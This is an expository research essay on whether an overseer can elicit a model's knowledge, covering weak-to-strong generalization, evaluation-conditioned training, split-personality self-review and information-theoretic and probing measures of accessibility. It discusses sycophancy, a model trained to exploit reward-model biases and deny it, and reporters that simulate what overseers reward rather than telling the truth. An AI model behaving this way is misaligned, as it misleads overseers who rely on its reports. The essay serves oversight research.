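In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for human overseers with limited knowledge. According to the summary by Harris, Corra and colleagues in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the strong students corrected some but not all of their teachers' errors without seeing the true answers. Unsupervised training on task-related material beforehand reliably helped the students recover the right answers.

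A natural score for such a student is how much of the gap it closes. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on true answers is right 90% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, the last student has closed half the gap. The score depends heavily on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose an engineer mislabels one patch in ten at random. A student that already understands faults can fit most of the labels with a simple rule, but would have to memorize the errors. If she instead always misses faults that depend on timing, "faulty, unless the fault depends on timing" is also a fairly simple rule, and it fits her labels perfectly.

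Unsupervised elicitation avoids bad labels by training the model, without any labels, to give answers that fit together. However, what a typical engineer would say about each patch may also fit together well. Canavan and colleagues found that no technique they tested, including unsupervised ones, was reliable across their three challenges.

Harris and colleagues tried to remove systematic errors by describing them to the model. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training question comes with a description of whoever is judging the answer. After training, the overseer describes an ideal judge and asks the model to answer for that judge. The method uses the tendency that worried Christiano, in which a model learns to give each judge the answer that judge rewards. Such a model should answer truthfully when the judge rewards only the truth, at least if it treats the description as true.

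They tested this on one-digit sums with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user proposed an answer and the model said whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that measured how suggestible the judge was. A label in the question indicated how large s was. After training, they set the label to 0%, lower than any the model had seen.

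Across nine training runs, the rate of false agreement averaged 21.6% with this method. It was 47.9% for models without labels and 47.6% for models with random labels, so the extra text by itself didn't help. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. The averages for this method combine six runs in which the model learned to follow the label and three in which it remained sycophantic.

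The task was fairly favourable to the method. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same average reward in training as correcting it, 1, so the models without labels had little incentive to favour either. The labelled models had already been trained with many judges with s below 1, who gave more reward for the truth, and the new label only required them to extrapolate further in the same direction. The model could also presumably add one-digit numbers. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether training can restore honest answers to questions a model can already answer correctly, but not on whether it can do so when every judge in training makes the same mistake.

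Harris and colleagues ran a second experiment on political writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one-sided texts, told it which of four editorial viewpoints each text came from, and then asked it for an unbiased text. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the paired responses to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% for the same training without viewpoint labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the method prevented a little under half of the damage that the one-sided texts caused. The grader was a close relative of the model that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treated the results as only directional.

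They also discussed the objection that a model may use the description only to infer which real judge is evaluating it. If the model has learned that no ideal judge exists, it might keep giving the answers that the real judges reward. Harris and colleagues expected models to answer, to some extent, as if even hypothetical descriptions were true, but were uncertain about this.

### Training a model to report on itself

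The overseer can also change who produces the labels and what information they have. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, reasoned that if someone who sees only a model's output could have written the training answers, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that person. They therefore gave the labeller extra information. For each task, they collected one response to a neutral prompt and one to a prompt designed to encourage misbehaviour, such as flattery. They gave a stronger model both responses, told it which prompt had produced each, and had it write the review that the reporter should learn to give.

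The reporter is a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. It stays off while the main model writes a response, so training it can't affect the main model's responses. The overseer then switches it on, and the model reviews its own response as a second, "honest" persona.

The main test used a copy of a Llama-3.3-70B model that Anthropic had designed for auditing exercises. Its developers had trained it to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for mentioning a country's population in parentheses, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues left all of these biases out of the reviewer's training data.

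| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model, before reviewer training | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Trained reviewer, ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained reviewer, the model's own responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| The same, ordinary responses, unaltered internal state | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| The same, own responses, unaltered internal state | 96.6% | 78.0% |

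The ordinary Llama model had never learned the invented biases, so its 46.1% shows how well a reviewer can do from the text alone. But it also hadn't received the reviewer training, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% combines the effect of knowing about the biases with the effect of learning to review. A closer comparison would give an ordinary model the same reviewer training and have it judge the same responses.

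The text of the reviews is better evidence of elicitation. Many reviews described the particular bias that the model had exploited, and some named an invented Oxford study. The reviewers could not have learned these details from their reviewer training. The trained persona also often listed several of the biases when asked about itself, with no response to review. Accuracy stayed the same when the reviewer's training left out reward hacking and three related topics.

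The last two rows of the table help show what the reporter was reading. In the more accurate versions, the additional weights are active while the model rereads its response, so they can change how it processes the text. In the others, the reporter has to work from the internal state that the main model produced when it wrote the response. Average accuracy across the two columns falls from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. Most of the ability remains, but some of the higher figure may come from rereading the response to look for problems.

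Dietz and colleagues acknowledged that the reviewer probably relies partly on shortcuts, since another model wrote its training data. The reporter could also learn to simulate the better-informed labeller. This is harder than simulating an outsider, because the reporter has to predict what the labeller concluded from a response that the reporter never sees. The model's knowledge of its own reasons may be the best available evidence, which would make honest reporting easier than simulation. But the labeller makes mistakes, and a good enough simulator would repeat them.

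The method detected fabricated statistics poorly unless the reviewer had specifically trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggested that a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false. If so, the reporter has nothing to elicit. But the result would be the same if the model did represent the number as false and the training failed to elicit that knowledge.

Other researchers have trained models with labels from questions that are easy to settle, hoping that the training would transfer to harder ones. According to Dietz and colleagues, a method called Self-Report Fine-Tuning trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions, and the models then became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. They also cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than another model explains them. Labels for such explanations don't have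 to depend on anyone's opinion, because an experimenter can alter part of a model's internal state, see whether its answer changes, and train it to report whether that part affected the answer.

The engineer could do this for an irreproducible patch. If she altered the model's representation of one line of code and its verdict switched from "fault" to "no fault", she would have a correct label for the question "Did your verdict depend on this line?", even though nobody can determine whether the verdict was right. The trained reporter's answers would describe the model's reasoning, and she would still have to hope that the training transferred to questions about the patch.

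### What "can" has to mean

The criterion that a model "can be trained" to report something could mean merely that some successful training run exists, which would make almost everything accessible. If the engineer knows that exactly 30 of the 300 irreproducible patches are faulty, there are about 10⁴¹ possible lists of the faulty ones. Training a model to recite the correct list would produce perfectly accurate reports, even if the model had no information about the patches beforehand, but the engineer has no way to pick that list.

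The same problem affects a more formal version that Christiano sketched in reply to a commenter. This version assigns each accessible question a description and takes the simplest function that turns all these descriptions into the right answers. A new question is accessible if you can find a description of it that the same function also turns into the right answer. If "can find" means only that such a description exists, then any yes-or-no question counts as accessible. When the true answer is "yes", for example, we can reuse the description of an accessible question whose answer is "yes", although nobody could know to choose that description without already knowing the answer.

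Restricting the overseer to producible labels rules out the lucky list, but she may still be unable to recognize a successful run. In the experiment with sums, six of nine runs followed the label, and the experimenters could tell which six because they knew the sums. If the questions had been about irreproducible patches, the experimenters would have had nine reporters and no answers to check them against. Taking the majority verdict would have worked if six reporters were honest, but not if six were human simulators.

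As with transfer in general, a correct report is of little use to an overseer who has no reason to trust it. The reviewer's wording partly addresses this, since a "straightforward" protocol is presumably one that an overseer could set up without knowing the answer and that rewards the model for accuracy. But where nobody can produce a label, the loss does not favor the truth over the answer that the overseer would reward. She would need another reason to trust the report, such as evidence that honest reporters take less computation to run or an inspection of how her own reporter arrives at its answers.

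## Accessible as information usable by a limited observer

Under the usable-information criterion, a fact is accessible to an observer to the extent that seeing some data improves her predictions of it. The improvement is measured in bits and depends on which prediction rules she can use. In the patch example, the observer might be the engineer, and the data might be the patch's code, the model's report on it, or the model's internal activations.

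In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined this quantity for any observer with limited computing power. They applied it to problems such as inferring which genes regulate which others, but not to AI oversight. Treating the observer as an overseer extends their theory, as do all the calculations about the engineer and her patches.

### Why Shannon information is the wrong measure

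Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty as entropy. If someone assigns probability p to the true answer, their loss is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p is 100%, 1 if p is 50%, and about 3.3 if p is 10%. Entropy is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve. The mutual information between X and Y is how much learning X lowers the entropy of Y.

The mutual information between X and Y measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about Y from X. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with infinite computation could decrypt them. If the opponent used RSA, a public-key cipher, the encrypted text has exactly as much mutual information with the plans as the plain text does, yet nobody without the private key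 can read it. By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y, so decrypting the messages would gain nothing by this measure.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from language. If we assign each distinct sentence its own arbitrary number, that number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the language model BERT's representation does, though the representation is obviously more useful.

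Shannon's measure would make almost everything accessible to an overseer. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and inputs could in principle calculate all its activations, so nothing the model computed from those inputs would count as hidden.

### Entropy for an observer with limited rules

Xu and colleagues start from a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules the observer may use. Each rule f takes the data x, or a blank input ∅, and returns a probability for every possible answer. Write f[x](y) for the probability that it gives to answer y after seeing x. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that rules in V can reach or approach when they see the data:

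H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

The V-entropy is the same thing without the data:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)].

V-information is the difference, or how much the data help:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Other choices of V give other familiar quantities. For example, if the observer may use only linear rules with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

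V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which means the observer can always ignore the data. Whenever a rule in V can output some set of probabilities P, V must also contain a rule that outputs P for every input, including the blank one. This condition ensures that V-information is never negative, because the observer can keep using her best prediction without the data once she has them. It also ensures that V-information is zero if X and Y are independent.

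Real observers may not be able to ignore information they are given. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B became a less accurate judge after reading the debates. V-information could not measure this harm, because its definition assumes that the judge could have ignored the debates.

### An exclusive-or that a linear observer cannot use

Two fair coin tosses give the bits X₁ and X₂, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Without seeing the bits, an observer can do no better than assign each value of Y a probability of 50%, so her V-entropy for Y is 1 bit.

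Suppose her rules are linear, meaning that the log-odds she gives to Y = 1 have the form a + bX₁ + cX₂. The log-odds for the two matching cases, 00 and 11, add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the log-odds for 01 and 10. She wants the first pair to be low and the second pair to be high, but their sums are always equal. Any confidence she gains in the right answer in some cases is therefore offset in others, and a confident mistake raises her loss more than an equally confident correct answer lowers it. She can do no better than assigning Y = 1 a probability of 50% every time, so her loss is still 1 bit and the data give her 0 bits of usable information.

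If she may also use the product X₁X₂, she can calculate X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂, which equals Y. By making her predictions more and more confident, she can bring the loss as close to 0 as she likes. The same two bits now give her 1 bit of usable information.

The linear observer looks better when judged by accuracy. She can get three of the four cases right by guessing "different" unless both bits are 0. But if she assigns log-odds of 1 to the right answer in those three cases, she must assign it −3 in the fourth, and her average loss is about 1.44 bits. Always saying 50% gives a loss of only 1 bit, so her probabilities are worse than that even though she is right 75% of the time. This matters to an overseer who needs to know how far to trust each answer.

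### How computation creates usable information

Suppose somebody else multiplies the two bits and gives the linear observer the product. She now gains 1 bit, even though the product contains nothing that her own two bits didn't determine. This violates the data processing inequality, as Xu and colleagues intended. They wrote t for a decryption program and took V to be a class of language-processing rules, so that

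I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

The same reasoning explains why a model's report can be useful. If a model reads only the patch and reports a fault, its report adds no Shannon information for someone who already has the patch and the weights. The report may still add usable information, because the model has done work that the engineer couldn't do in her 600 hours.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can change when the two variables are swapped. Xu and colleagues point out that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If h is such a function and V contains every rule that runs in polynomial time, the observer can learn a great deal about h(X) from X but very little about X from h(X). The engineer might face the same asymmetry with the irreproducible patches. If she knew that a patch mishandled a certain sequence of messages, she could perhaps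 predict which records it would corrupt, but working back from corrupted records to the fault could be far harder.

### What a loss of 0.20 bits would mean for the patches

If the engineer knew only that 10% of the patches were faulty, she would do best to give each one a 10% chance. Her average loss would be

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits per patch.

Suppose she could lower this to 0.20 bits by reading the model's reports. The reports would then contain 0.269 bits of usable information per patch, about 57% of what she was missing. Reports that flagged 100 patches, 81 of which were faulty, and missed 19 other faulty patches would have roughly this effect.

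Average loss can hide the same kind of failure as average accuracy. If the reports are always right about the 700 quick and slow patches but give no information about the irreproducible ones, her loss is 0 on the first group and stays at 0.469 bits on the second. Her average loss is 0.141 bits, which is better than 0.20, even though she has learned nothing about the irreproducible patches.

### Why a more capable observer can score lower

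Enlarging the family of rules can increase or decrease the amount of accessible information. V-information is the difference between two entropies, each of which is a best achievable loss, and adding rules can lower both entropies but can't raise either.

An observer might be allowed to give a patch only a 1% or a 99% chance of being faulty. Without data, she does best to say 1% every time, and her loss is about 0.677 bits. If the data plainly show which patches are faulty, she can say 99% for those and 1% for the rest, and her loss falls to about 0.014 bits. Her V-information is the difference, 0.663 bits.

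If she can also assign any single probability to every patch, she can say 10% when she has no data, so her V-entropy falls to 0.469 bits. Her best loss with the data doesn't change, so her V-information falls to 0.455 bits. She predicts at least as well as before with or without the data, but the data appear less accessible to her because her predictions without them have improved.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) avoids this by assuming that both families can match the overall frequency of each answer. The V-entropies are then equal, so the larger family has at least as much usable information. Anyone comparing two overseers should check this assumption or compare their remaining losses directly.

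### Estimating it from data

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information by training two copies of a model to predict the answers, one from the data and the other from a blank input. They then subtract the first copy's loss on held-out test examples from the second's. The method requires correct answers for the training and test examples, and both sets must come from the same distribution.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose the log-probability that any rule in V gives to any answer lies between −B and B. Then with N independent examples, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

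4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise in N examples. It is larger for richer families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem also takes the best rule in V for the sample, rather than whatever rule a training run happens to find.

This guarantee is useless to the engineer. If she restricts her rules to probabilities between 1% and 99%, B is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With 300 labelled patches and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then about 2.1 bits, although at most 0.469 bits were available. She would need over half a million patches to reduce that term to 0.05 bits. Worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, so her actual error would probably be much smaller, but she couldn't conclude that from the theorem.

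The bound also applies only to patches like the ones she labelled. If she labels the 300 quick patches, she can estimate how much she can learn about quick patches from the model's reports. That estimate doesn't cover the irreproducible patches, which come from a different distribution and have no labels.

She also cannot be sure that training has found the best rule. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this for neural networks. It also notes that an estimate may come out slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero, so it counts information as present only if the estimate exceeds a tolerance, usually 0.01 bits. The choice of tolerance can change the conclusion. In a dataset of tweets, the paper estimated 0.649 bits of usable information about whether a tweet was hateful or offensive, and 0.563 bits from a list of offensive words alone. The rest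 of the tweet therefore seems to add 0.086 bits, which counts as information if the tolerance is 0.01 but not if it is 0.1.

A poorly trained rule usually makes the data look less informative than they are, and overtraining can do the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten rounds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the end, accuracy on new examples had fallen only slightly from its peak, but estimated V-information was at its lowest. The models became less sure of right answers long before they began to get them wrong. A low estimate can therefore reflect bad training rather than inaccessible information.

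### One answer at a time

Pointwise V-information, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, gives a score to each example. Write g for the best rule without the data and g′ for the best rule with them. If the right answer for x is y, then

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Without the reports, the engineer gives every patch a 10% chance of a fault. If a report raises her estimate for a faulty patch to 80%, the score is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. If the report lowers her estimate to 2%, the score is about −2.3 bits, because her estimate would have been more accurate without the report. Individual scores can be negative, although V-information itself can't.

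These scores would reveal the failure that the average loss of 0.141 bits hid. The engineer could average them separately for the quick, slow and irreproducible patches. Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that the average for a group is not the group's own V-information, because the rules were fitted to the whole distribution. A score also depends on the other examples. If half of all patches were faulty, the engineer would start from 50%, and a correct report that raised her estimate to 80% would score only 0.68 bits.

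However, the formula contains y, so she can calculate the score only for patches whose true status she already knows. She can use pointwise scores to learn which kinds of known fact were accessible, but she has to guess whether unknown facts of the same kind are too. Her labels also have to be right. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset turned out to be mislabelled.

### What the overseer already has

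An overseer usually wants to know what a model can add to her own knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues extended V-information to this case. If B is what she has already and R is the new source, the conditional V-information is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

They estimate it by training one predictor on B alone and another on B and R together. The older method trained one predictor on B and one on R, then subtracted one result from the other. That difference doesn't account for whether R contains the information missing from B.

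In the experiments, B was a fixed representation of each word, R was a layer of a language model, and Y was a grammatical property such as the word's part of speech. For the model ELMo, the older method gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from information that the word already supplied.

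The exclusive-or example shows why an overseer might need the conditional version. Suppose the engineer knows X₁ and the model's answer is X₂. Neither bit alone gives any information about Y, so the model's answer scores 0 by itself. If she can use the product of the two bits, the conditional score is 1 bit. For the patches, B could be everything she can work out in her 600 hours, and R the model's report. A report that only repeats what she would have found then scores close to zero.

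### Epiplexity, and the cost of finding the rule

V-information assumes that the observer already has the best rule in V for the task. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V-entropy limits how long a rule takes to run, but not how long it takes to find. Suppose every message is encrypted with the same RSA key, and V contains every rule that runs quickly. One of those rules has the private key built in and can decrypt every message. The messages would then count as readable under V-information, although nobody could find that rule in practice.

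Finzi and colleagues instead look for the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and P must run within a time limit T. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of the data, and its remaining expected loss the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to her.

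Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can vary independently. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. For one update rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result almost perfectly, so both quantities were low. For another, the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was low. For a third, they improved slowly as they discovered more structure, and epiplexity was high.

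A conditional version of epiplexity covers predictions of Y from X. Applied to the patches, it would separate how well the engineer can predict faults from how much she must learn to do so. Suppose a 150-bit program reads the model's reports and leaves 200 bits of uncertainty about the 1,000 patches, for a total of 350. A program that always predicts a 10% chance of a fault is very short but leaves 469 bits of uncertainty. A program that lists the 100 faulty patches leaves none, but the list takes about 464 bits. If no other program has a smaller total than the first, the epiplexity is that program's length, 150 bits. Because program length counts toward the total, the facts no longer become accessible just because a program happens to list the right answers, as they could when accessibility required only that some successful training run exist.

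This only partly removes the assumption that the observer has found the best rule. The formal definition still allows a program with the RSA key built in, and the only penalty is the length of the key, which is small if there are many messages. The practical estimates are stricter because they consider only trained neural networks and count the computation used in training toward the time limit. One estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic and offer a more rigorous one that typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

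Epiplexity was developed mainly to help choose training data, and it doesn't depend on any particular task. Much of what an observer learns from data with high epiplexity may therefore have no bearing on her question. The conditional version is more relevant to oversight, but it again needs examples of Y.

### Human observers

When the observer is a neural network, V can be the set of rules that its architecture can represent. V can also be the set of linear probes, which read facts from a model's activations. But nobody can write down the set of rules available to an engineer, let alone a team of engineers with assistants.

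It might be enough to estimate how well people predict, without describing the rules they use. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, did this for product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They first measured how much a listing's text revealed about whether an AI shopping agent would choose the product. This machine-usable information was 0.143 bits higher in listings created after ChatGPT's release. They then showed listings to paid respondents, who made their own choices and estimated the chance that another person who saw the listing could guess those choices. Human-usable information was 0.015 bits lower in the newer listings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014.

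The study supports treating the two observers separately, since the text became more informative for the machine with little or no change for people. But the respondents knew the right answers, because they were predicting how guessable their own choices were, whereas an engineer looking at an irreproducible patch does not. Frey and Ethayarajh connect their work with scalable oversight, suggesting that humans will need to discover how AI agents steer one another, but they do not apply their measure to what a model knows.

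Substituting another predictive family V for the human one could easily give the wrong answer about what information is accessible. Xu and colleagues tested representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of neural network, and found that other kinds could still recover it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, likewise found that layers of image classifiers looked more alike when an observer could use a richer set of transformations to match them. They see the choice of V as a useful freedom, but an overseer has less of it because her V must describe what she can actually do.

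### Usable reports from a dishonest reporter

A reporter can supply a lot of usable information without being honest. Suppose it reports "fault" for every sound patch and "no fault" for every faulty one. Once the engineer has seen a few labelled examples, she can reverse its answers with even a linear rule, so its reports give her the full 0.469 bits per patch.

The more worrying reporter answers correctly wherever she can check. The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the quick patches, so both give her 0.469 bits per patch. The human simulator could be wrong about every faulty irreproducible patch without lowering that estimate. Pointwise scores would reveal these errors if she knew which of those patches were faulty, and conditional V-information would need the same labels. Epiplexity could measure the complexity of the rule that predicts the reporter's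 answers, but a complex rule may describe either an honest reporter or a good simulation of her.

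## Accessible as what a simple probe can read from activations

Under the probing criterion, a fact is accessible if a small model, the probe, can predict it from the larger model's activations, the numbers that the larger model calculates as it processes an input. The overseer can use a probe even if the model wouldn't answer her questions, but she needs access to its internals. The engineer with the 1,000 patches has lacked that access so far, but suppose she now gets it.

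### The procedure

She runs the model on each patch and saves the activations at one layer, say 4,000 numbers per patch. Then she chooses a class of probes. The most common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(fault) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. She trains the weights on patches whose status she knows and tests the probe on others she held out. If she has labelled the 300 quick patches, she might train on 200 and test on the other 100.

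Only the result on the withheld patches is informative, because a linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually fit any set of 200 labels perfectly, even labels she assigned by tossing a coin. Accuracy is also a poor score when faults are rare. If 10 of the 100 withheld patches are faulty, always answering "no fault" is right 90% of the time. A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random faulty patch higher than a random sound one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. With 10 faulty patches and 90 sound ones, there are 900 pairs, and a probe that ranks 810 of them correctly scores 0.9. Such a probe might still flag about 14 sound patches in order to catch 8 of the 10 faults.

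Finally, she runs controls to find out what produced the score. She repeats everything on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about software, and in other controls she changes the labels.

### Why the probe has to be simple

Activations often preserve most of the input. If they preserve enough to reconstruct a patch's code, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the code, review it and find the fault itself. Its success would then be evidence about the probe, not the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

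"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measures how well a probe can do by memorizing labels. The real task is to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so if "river" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

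| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real task and over 21 points on the random one, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorizing. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them in training, did not reliably improve selectivity, but very small hidden layers did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words may simply be easier to identify from the first layer.

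The engineer could build a similar control. Suppose 20 developers wrote the quick patches, and a few of them wrote most of the faulty ones. A probe could then do well from coding style alone. To test for this, she could give each developer a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If that probe does well, the first one may have relied on style too. She could also shuffle the true labels among patches by the same developer, which preserves each developer's fault rate but removes any other connection between the labels and the code.

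*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both controls to current language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when an experimenter copies it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might succeed by reading only a state's position. In all 50 comparisons, the real probes still beat probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

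*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has a single label in the control, so the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seems to mislead. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation can still help a probe predict random labels, because the control requires the word's identity, which the representation may supply very clearly.

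A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Given these objections, it seems safer to treat it only as evidence that the probe did not just memorize.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring probes by how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. If the engineer and a colleague both have the activations, but only the engineer has the labels, the score is the number of bits she must send for the colleague to recover every label.

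In one version, the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. The colleague has no probe at first, so the first block of t₁ labels costs log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probe after block i, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels in the next block.

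For the 300 quick patches, suppose the first 20 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 20 take 0.5 bits each, the next 40 take 0.3, the next 80 take 0.2 and the last 140 take 0.1. The total is 72 bits. If the two of them ignored the activations and knew only that 10% of patches are faulty, the labels would take about 141 bits. With a probe that learned only this fault rate, the labels would take about 151 bits, because the first 20 would still take 1 bit each. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore get very different scores if one needed many more examples to reach it.

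The other version sends the probe's weights directly, with only as much precision as they need, and then sends whatever the probe leaves uncertain. This table gives the lengths from that version in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
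| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In the first row, accuracy makes the random labels look better encoded than the real ones, while description length ranks them correctly. Of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, accuracy ranked the labels incorrectly in eight and description length in none.

Their experiments with random weights show more directly how probe accuracy could mislead an overseer. They kept ELMo's word layer but replaced everything above it with random matrices. Probes on the first random layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. Description length showed a larger difference, at 273 for the random layer and 209 for the trained network. Without the comparison, an overseer might have taken 95.7% accuracy as proof that the layer had learned grammar.

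Description length measures accessibility by degree, so the overseer still has to decide how many bits are too many. As with V-information, bad training can also distort the estimate.

### Maps that fit any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that probes still need to be restricted even under a stronger standard of evidence, in which the experimenter changes the activations and checks that the output changes as predicted.

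Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter trains a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. For example, an algorithm for completing "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to" might find the repeated name and output the other one. To test whether the network does this, the experimenter runs it on two such sentences, translates both internal states, swaps one variable between them, and translates the result back into activations. The test succeeds if the network then gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

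Sutter and colleagues proved that any network passes this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex and some fairly weak assumptions hold. Roughly, these are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. The map can then identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that produce the required output. In experiments, they reached 100% accuracy on the name task with randomly weighted language models. They also fitted the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

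Some studies have found information that networks encode non-linearly, so an experimenter who allows only linear maps will miss it. But if she allows non-linear maps, she has no principled way to limit their complexity, and the most powerful ones succeed on everything. Sutter and colleagues found, however, that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on. This suggests that the simplicity of a successful map can be informative even though its existence is not, which is also the idea behind description length.

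### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4, and the model learned to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

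Li and colleagues then tested whether probes could read the board from the network's activations. Each probe classified squares as black, white or empty, across all 64 squares. Linear probes did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%, compared with over 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

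Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The table gives the error at the best layer in their experiments, which used different baselines from the earlier paper's.

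| Method | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest colour for that square and move | black, white, empty | 38.2% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
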